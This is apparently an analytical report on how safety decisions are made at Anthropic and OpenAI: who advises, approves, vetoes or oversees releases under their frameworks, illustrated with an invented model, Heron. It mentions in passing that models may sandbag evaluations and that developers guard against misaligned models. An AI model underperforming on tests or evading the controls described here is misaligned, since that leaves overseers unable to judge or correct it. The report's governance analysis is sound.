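# Who decides on safety inside frontier AI companies

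## What has to be decided, and what kinds of authority are there?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leading ones publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous abilities a model might have to the safeguards the company will apply, and set out how the company decides. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, these voluntary frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

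Each time a company trains a stronger model, somebody has to apply the framework by judging how dangerous the model is and whether its protections are good enough. It matters a great deal whether that person can stop a release or only object to it.

### Thresholds and their safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or further review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is what those people could do with the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop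 a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole cycle of engineering a biological threat without human intervention.

The harms OpenAI has in mind here are thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold is lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, where severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. When OpenAI (2026) published that document on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

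Each threshold has matching safeguards. At High in biology, OpenAI requires strong security to prevent theft of the model, and protections against misuse before it releases the model to the public. The company might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or limit access to users it trusts. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI's framework says to halt further development until the company has specified what safeguards would be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar biological threshold, which the company pairs with classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections.

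### From a test score to a determination

No company can test a biological threshold directly, because that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so evaluation teams measure stand-ins. At OpenAI these start with automated tests, some of which cover the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. For each test the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the real one. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If the reviewers want more evidence, they can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or studies in a working laboratory. After these steps, the company makes its determination, a formal conclusion about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

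A test score can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may answer written questions well and still be little help to a novice in a lab. It may also score badly because the testers did not bring out its full ability, so OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what users may later extract. The company also studies whether models perform worse in tests than in real conditions, which researchers call sandbagging.

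For these reasons, the OpenAI governance framework describes the threshold decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule this out. This cautious approach shifts the burden of proof, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence rules out a crossing. OpenAI presents it as an example of past practice and does not promise to do the same every time.

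More precise thresholds would help only so far. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research already includes numbers. It is met if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automation. The acceleration Anthropic looks for is a doubling of the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would bring two years' worth of progress, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Somebody can estimate that factor, but it doesn't show what caused the doubling, and Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of it.

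Whether safeguards are sufficient is even harder to reduce to a number. OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" for safety. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges that this flexibility means one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

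People at OpenAI had to decide how to act on early results about its Astra model before the company had determined whether the model met a safety threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had paused work on Astra after finding that it might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it.

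### The decisions that recur

Five decisions recur under these frameworks: whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are sufficient, whether staff may use the model internally, whether the company may release it, and whether to change the framework.

OpenAI staff compile a report on safeguards that lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to a protection, and gives evidence of how well the protection works. The report also estimates the residual risk, which is the risk left once the safeguards are in place. Reviewers can find the safeguards adequate, ask for more testing, or call for stronger measures or a more limited release. Under the later governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds measures that reduce the risk, though deciding what level is acceptable takes judgement.

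Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is easy to overlook because the public does not see it. Employees may use a model long before customers do, and may give it access to the company's code and computers. Safeguards do not always apply at this stage. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires protections against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. A High rating in biology requires security controls, but protections against misuse are required only before external release. A company can therefore find that a model has crossed a threshold and keep using it internally much as before.

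When a company decides whether to release a model, it usually also decides who gets access and on what conditions. Anthropic must also explain, in the periodic Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its models, whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

Changing the framework can alter the terms of all the other decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with one that separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A safety officer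 applying the 2026 text has a weaker promise to enforce than one applying the 2025 text.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it too was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Most of the current text dates from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Five kinds of authority

Company documents use words such as "review" and "oversight" loosely, so this report distinguishes five kinds of authority by what a person or body can do when it disagrees with a decision.

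- To advise is to make a recommendation that the decision-maker is free to reject. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards, and the company's top leadership accepts or rejects what it recommends.
- To approve is to give a consent without which the step cannot go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the RSP, approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it.
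- To veto is to stop a step that would otherwise go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, senior leaders including the head of safety and the chief scientist review the documents, and any one of them can halt the run. The guidelines concern training, not release, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice.
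- To oversee afterwards is to examine a decision that others have already taken, with whatever power the overseer has to order a correction. OpenAI gives the oversight of leadership's decisions to its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).
- To be notified is to learn of a decision and perhaps the reasons for it, with no power over it. After approving a Risk Report, Anthropic's chief executive and RSO share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that elects directors.

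Someone who must approve a release and someone who can veto it can both stop it by objecting. The two powers differ when the holder does nothing, because a release that needs approval stays blocked until it is given, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. If two people must both approve, either can block the release.

The same body can hold different authority over different decisions. Anthropic's board and the LTBT normally only receive the Risk Report, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The board approves changes to the RSP, and the LTBT advises on them. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for updating the governance framework, and material updates go to the SSC "for oversight", which leaves open whether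 the committee could refuse one.

### The usual layers

Most of these arrangements have four layers. Evaluation teams run the tests and write up the results. A reviewing officer or group, such as the RSO or the SAG, reads the write-up and recommends what should follow. The chief executive, sometimes with other senior leaders, makes or shares in the decision. The top layer is the board, one of its committees, or a separate body such as the LTBT.

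The evaluators know the evidence best but usually have the least say over what happens next. Directors can in principle dismiss the chief executive, but they learn about a model mostly from documents written by people below them. Many questions never reach the board. For example, if a model at OpenAI stays under the indicative thresholds in the automated tests, the SAG may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action.

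### One result, several outcomes

An invented case shows how much the layer matters. A developer has trained a model, Heron, and plans to release it in ten days. Its framework has a biological threshold like OpenAI's High level. The evaluation team decided beforehand that a score of 70% on an automated troubleshooting test would suggest that a model had crossed the threshold. Heron scores 66% in the standard set-up and 73% once the team gives it better tools. Three biologists then try the model. Two think it would give a novice real help, but the third finds mistakes that would ruin the work and that a novice would miss. The team reports that it cannot rule out that Heron has crossed the threshold. The filters for biological questions need another six weeks of testing.

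The head of safety and the chief executive read the same report and reasonably disagree about whether Heron has crossed the threshold. The head of safety concludes that it has, while the chief executive thinks it came close but did not.

If the release needs the head of safety's approval, Heron does not go out in ten days. The chief executive can wait for the filters, commission more tests, or propose a smaller release to vetted laboratories. A veto would cause the same delay if the head of safety used it in time. If the head of safety were on leave that week with no stand-in, the release would go ahead under a veto rule but wait under an approval rule.

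Now suppose the head of safety can only advise. The chief executive sides with the third biologist, determines that Heron is below the threshold and releases it on schedule. The head of safety's objection is kept on file but can't stop the release. The unfinished filters don't stop it either, because the framework requires them only for models that have crossed the threshold. The chief executive's decision about the threshold therefore also decides whether the safeguards must be in place.

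The board's safety committee meets a month later. If it has the power to correct decisions, it can order the company to withdraw Heron or add the filters, though by then the public has had the model for weeks. If the company had published Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the model and let anyone run a copy), no order could recall the copies. If the committee is only entitled to notice, its members learn that the release happened and, if the summary mentions it, that the head of safety objected. They would need some other power to act, such as the board's power to replace the chief executive.

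In every version, the developer's own staff can keep using Heron in the meantime, because the biological filters apply only to outside release. Every version also assumes that the report included the 73% score. If the evaluation team had run only the standard set-up, the head of safety would have seen a score of 66%, below the indicative threshold, and might have closed the matter without anyone more senior hearing of it.

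## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

In the Heron example, the head of safety could stop the release only with the power to approve or veto it. Anthropic's RSO shares the power to approve with the chief executive. The rules are in version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current when it last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

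### The six duties

Anthropic gives the RSO six duties and notes that there may be others:

1. Propose changes to the RSP when it needs them.
2. Approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the RSP.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the RSP, including whether the work gets enough resources.
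5. Receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the RSP.
6. Make judgement calls about what the RSP means and how it applies.

The RSO can stop a model only by refusing to approve a relevant decision, and Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant. The RSO reviews contracts, but the policy has no rule for a contract that conflicts with it.

The duty to interpret the policy is less conspicuous but may matter as much, because many of the rules use imprecise terms. For example, a Risk Report has to cover an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. The RSO decides what counts as significant. If the RSO reads a rule narrowly, a model can fall outside it without anyone breaking the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural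 commitments, but that review does not focus on whether the company reached the right results.

### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when the company adopted version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. At the same time, Anthropic began recruiting a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work. It does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan.

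Both men therefore held the job alongside a senior technical post. A chief science officer understands the evidence and has the standing to argue with a chief executive, but he must also judge models that come out of research he helps to lead.

### From draft to approval

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every public model and the riskier internal ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

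The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and they may revise the draft. Usually they also ask trusted outsiders for comments at this stage, which is less formal than the outside review described below. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also included a review by Claude, the company's AI model, of the report's misalignment assessment.

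The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. An RSO could accept that a report describes the dangers fairly and still refuse to approve the release it is meant to support.

The approved report goes to the board and the LTBT with the internal feedback attached. Anthropic does not promise to pass on the outsiders' comments.

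At least 200 employees also receive the full report. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it needed to control some sensitive information more tightly as it grew. Fewer people can now compare the full report with the public version and object if the public version is misleading.

These steps apply to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes less often than it releases models. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The RSP sets out no approval steps for these analyses, so the RSO's authority over a release between reports comes from the general duty to approve relevant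 decisions. The next Risk Report must cover internal deployments that would otherwise have gone unreviewed, explain how the company decided on them, and assess whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

### If the two approvers disagree

The policy contains no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO, such as a tie-break, a deadline or an appeal to the board. Anthropic writes only that the two "will make the ultimate determination". The most natural reading is that both must agree, which would let either block a step.

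How much that helps an RSO depends on who can appoint or remove one, which the policy does not say. The RSO is a member of staff, and a chief executive who was refused by the RSO could presumably look for a more agreeable one, unless the board objected.

The board might not hear of the dispute in time to object. The duty to inform the board and the LTBT begins only once the two executives have approved a report. If the RSO refuses, nothing in this procedure obliges anyone to tell the directors. If the RSO refuses at first but later approves, the directors receive the decision and the internal feedback, which might not mention the dispute. The LTBT's trustees have a somewhat better chance of finding out, because Anthropic must brief them regularly on developments related to Risk Reports.

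For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop any insider, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how staff use the models. thezvi welcomed this recommendation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading of the rewritten policy. But the recommendation is about misuse of a model, so it would not help a Responsible Scaling Officer who had lost an argument about a release.

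### Outside review can come too late

Anthropic calls formal outside review an experiment and promises to "work toward" making it a regular practice. Review is compulsory if the LTBT requests it. It is also compulsory if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the report's public version is "significantly redacted".

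The chief executive and the RSO approve the report before the board and the LTBT receive it. External reviewers get a nearly complete copy within a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so even an on-time review can finish about five weeks after the board and the LTBT get the report. Anthropic hopes external reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the LTBT do their own review, and it may later require this. Even then, the chief executive and the RSO could still approve the report before the external review is finished.

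So far, reviews have taken longer. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, examined the part of the February 2026 report that deals with automated research. It first reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* then took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended better surveys of how staff use the models, with larger samples and more finely graded answers. An outside review can therefore still improve a report months after the executives approved it.

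In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other confidential data. If the models had crossed the threshold, the chief executive and the RSO had approved a report that was wrong about it. Readers learned of the doubt only when the review appeared on 5 November, more than two months after the report.

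At the time, Anthropic had not concluded that it had met the threshold, so the rule for highly capable models did not require it to seek this review. This is a weakness in the rule, because a company that underestimates its models also avoids the compulsory review that might correct the mistake, unless the LTBT asks for one.

Events in November made the rule harder to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on the 10th, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can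 be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The rule on outside review, however, is about models. On a narrow reading, no current model has crossed the threshold, so the next Risk Report does not require outside review. On a broad reading, the report does require it if the public version is heavily redacted, because Anthropic defines the threshold partly by the pace of progress it expects and writes that the threshold is meant to match its definition of highly capable models. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better. The RSO chooses between the two readings because the choice is a question of interpretation.

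The RSO has more freedom over redactions. A report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT judges that the cuts keep outside readers from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. Any one of the four appears to be enough, so an RSO who wants outside scrutiny of a highly capable model can get it without the chief executive's agreement.

### The exception for marginal risk

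The exception that brings in the board and the LTBT applies when a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the plan, and either can stop it by withholding approval.

The argument deserves this extra check because so many companies can make it. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully argue that holding back its own would make little difference while the other two are on sale. If all three release their models for that reason, the public is exposed to all of them, and no company has had to show that its model is safe.

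A lower threshold applies to what the report must contain. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and relies even "partly" on a marginal analysis, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. A report can therefore include a comparison with competitors without needing the board's approval, as long as the comparison doesn't play a major role.

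Anthropic does not specify who decides whether an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision. That would fall to the RSO, who has the duty to interpret the policy but is also one of the two people whose decision would need further approval under the exception. A report might argue for a release on the grounds that the filters make biological misuse unlikely and that rival models already give the same help. A sensible test is to ask whether the company would still go ahead without the argument about rivals. If the filters are good enough by themselves, the board has no vote. But how good the filters are is also a matter of judgement, and the executives know that there will be no vote if they are confident in the filters. Directors and trustees who disagreed could say so when they received the report, but the company might already have acted on it by then.

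### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The LTBT is best known for its power over the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the company's planned share sale, says that the LTBT's financially disinterested trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its recent recruits come from outside the AI industry. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reported that Stubbs followed in October.

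The LTBT at first had a smaller role under the RSP itself. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave it two new powers. It can require Anthropic to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report or particular sections of one, and it approves the choice of outside reviewers, whether or not it requested the review. The same version made briefings for the trustees a formal requirement. Anthropic says these cover model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

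These powers matter most when executives are confident in a report that the trustees doubt. Without them, the trustees would have had to rely on the company's account or find experts informally. Now they can insist on a second opinion even if Anthropic believes its models are well below the threshold.

Anthropic selects candidate reviewers and consults the board, but it cannot appoint anyone the LTBT rejects, which guards against Anthropic choosing a friendly reviewer. Under the RSP, reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work may not have close personal ties to anyone there.

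However, a request for review does not suspend a release, and Anthropic does not have to follow the reviewers' recommendations. The review may also be private, in which case the public might never learn that the trustees had doubts. The policy does not specify whether the LTBT or the company chooses between a public and a private review. Outside the marginal risk exception, the LTBT can find out that a decision was poor but has no power under the RSP to reverse it.

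### How the RSO's authority has changed

GovAI notes that Anthropic first committed to appointing an RSO in version 1 of its policy, in September 2023. That version left the RSO fairly little to interpret. It tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It also fixed many details of the testing in advance, including the share of computing power that testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and required the board to approve the tests beforehand.

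Exact rules also made failures easy to see. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Testers had also replaced tasks named in the policy, left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, or run tests that could not show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

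Version 2, in October 2024, gave more discretion to the people applying the rules. Anthropic expanded the RSO's duties and stopped having the board approve tests in advance, saying that the best tests changed too often. Staff now had to make a positive case, in a Capability Report, that a model was far enough below a threshold. A matching report covered safeguards, and the company added internal critics and outside experts to the process. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

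On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic (2026) promised that version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and in some respects it has. The Responsible Scaling Officer now helps to approve a regular report on all the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. Outsiders can see more of the company's reasoning than before, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to commission a check on it.

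The RSO's influence over the wording of the rules has become more important too. The RSO and the chief executive jointly propose changes, which the board then considers. The rules went through five versions between February and July 2026, and three of them altered the threshold for automated research. In February, the threshold was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, Anthropic had specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much, so that the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That may be right, but the change also narrows the conditions under which outside review becomes compulsory, and the RSO and the chief executive, who proposed it, also apply the threshold.

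The RSO lost the general promise to stop in version 3, but the policy still requires delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it must match those measures before continuing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

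Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it may also pause whenever it thinks fit, so an RSO can still refuse approval because a model seems too dangerous. But in most cases under version 3, the RSO has to persuade the chief executive that a halt is wise, whereas under version 2 the RSO could tell him that the policy required one.

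## How is authority divided at OpenAI?

OpenAI has no officer who can block a release by withholding approval, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can. The nearest equivalent is the Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it.

The rules are in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated on 15 April 2025. The company does not appear to have published the rewrite it announced in August 2026, and it was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra on 1 September.

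### The Safety Advisory Group

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. Neither of the company's frameworks names the members, fixes their number or reserves seats for safety staff. A chief executive who found the group obstructive could replace every member within a year by not reappointing them.

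For each release under the framework, the SAG sends the leadership a recommendation with its reasons. It can ask an outside expert for an opinion first. OpenAI wants the recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so members have to consider how much disruption their advice would cause.

The SAG decides a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision, in unclear cases, on whether the framework covers a model. A model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report or recommendation. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, so the unclear cases are more likely to be updates, new features, or agents that only staff use.

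If the members disagree, the chair decides for the group. There is no voting rule, so the chair could recommend releasing a model even if no other member thought it safe. OpenAI does not promise to pass a minority's view on to the leadership.

### What "OpenAI Leadership" means

In Appendix B, the term means the chief executive or one person the chief executive designates, although it suggests a committee. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the residual risk, and decides what resources the safety work gets. OpenAI sets no conditions on who the designee may be, so it could be the head of safety or an executive responsible for sales.

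The leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. In OpenAI's words, it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The rule is not limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer, so a chief executive could use it to release a model before the SAG had finished its review. Some rule of this kind makes sense because a company that discovers a serious danger may need to withdraw a model within hours, but OpenAI has a separate fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response.

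OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. How far this binds the chief executive depends on who makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the SAG determined that Heron, the invented model, had crossed the biological threshold. If that determination is final, OpenAI must hold Heron back until its filters are adequate. If the chief executive can reject it, OpenAI can release Heron on schedule. OpenAI lists threshold determinations among the SAG's tasks, which suggests that they are final, but it also reserves "all final decisions" for the leadership, which makes it more likely that the chief executive can reject them. Even if the SAG's determination is final, the chief executive would decide whether the unfinished filters were good enough.

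The same procedure applies if OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. At Anthropic, the board and the LTBT must approve a decision that relies heavily on a competitor's conduct as justification. OpenAI requires no extra approval, but it sets conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and find that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions would prevent a race to the bottom if OpenAI applied them honestly, but the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the company has met them.

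### What changed from the first version

OpenAI adopted the beta version of the framework on 18 December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the online AI policy collection AGORA, the company created the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team, and limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk.

Under the beta, the leadership already appointed the SAG and could act without it, and the board could reverse the leadership's decisions. The bigger change was in how much the rules left to judgement. The beta required OpenAI to score each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower, and develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

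In 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lowest levels, saying they had played no part in its work in practice. It also stopped measuring safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it called flawed. That criticism is reasonable, because a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer a more skilful attacker. But under the earlier version, a score above medium was a clear reason to stop. Under the 2025 version, the SAG and the chief executive must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it is harder for anyone else to show that they judged wrongly.

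The beta gave the Preparedness team the formal role of preparing evidence for the SAG. The 2025 version does not mention the team, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI has since disbanded it.

The board's access to information also changed. In 2023, OpenAI said directors would receive the relevant documents without having to ask. In 2025, it said the SSC would have "visibility into processes" and could require reports. Directors can request a report on an issue only if they already know there is something to ask about.

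### The board's safety committee

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, soon after it began training a new frontier model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* names its leaders as the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to advise the board on the safety of a company he ran.

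In September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman and Taylor left the committee. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency. OpenAI said its executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

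Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the SSC belongs to. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. The committee therefore has at least one member likely to take an argument for delay seriously. It is unclear whether D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve.

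Accounts differ on how much power the SSC has over releases. Under the 2025 framework, the committee may review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board, on which Altman sits, may reverse a decision or order a different course. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee could request delays until certain protections were in place. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, writes that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra.

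The most plausible way to reconcile these accounts is that the chief executive decides first and the SSC can then stop the release, a power this report calls a veto. The framework provides less support for a veto than OpenAI's 2024 announcement and its 2025 agreements with California and Delaware, which made Kolter's oversight a key condition of the company's restructuring.

A veto also works only if it comes before OpenAI acts. OpenAI has promised to brief the SSC on major releases, but not on smaller updates or internal deployment. It also has not promised to tell the committee when the chief executive rejects the SAG's advice, so the directors might not learn of such a decision until after OpenAI has acted on it.

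Kolter said in the interview that the SSC deals with the whole range of safety and security issues raised by widely used AI systems. The framework covers only the most severe harms, so the SSC could object to a product that the SAG had no reason to review.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 refers back to Appendix B for details of how the company decides on deployment, so the chief executive keeps the final decision. But OpenAI must now document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. For a model with filters against biological misuse, one such condition might be the discovery of a reliable way around them.

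Recommendations from the SAG and external experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". That qualification may apply only to the experts, but if it also applies to the SAG, OpenAI could justify a release without the SAG's advice. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would still need a written argument for accepting the risk, and directors or regulators might later examine that argument.

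The SAG may also have to consider a wider range of dangers. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, partly because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. But the governance framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. If so, the SAG will have little evidence on manipulation when it advises on a release.

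OpenAI divides legal responsibility by region. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk, the legal term for the large-scale dangers of these models, "for EU purposes". Its directors might be able to keep a model off the European market, but OpenAI sets out no procedure for this, and they would be opposing a decision made higher up in their corporate group.

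The two frameworks have different rules for amendments. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board must approve changes to the RSP. For the governance framework, OpenAI lists those who may propose changes:

- the SAG
- the heads of safety systems and preparedness
- the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer
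- the general counsel
- executive leadership

Material changes go to the Irish board as well as the SSC, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI calls this an "update and approval process" but does not specify who approves the changes. The list of people who may propose a change does not include the directors of either board. Directors who thought the rules too weak would have to persuade someone on the list to propose a change or rely on their general powers as directors.

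### Who holds which authority

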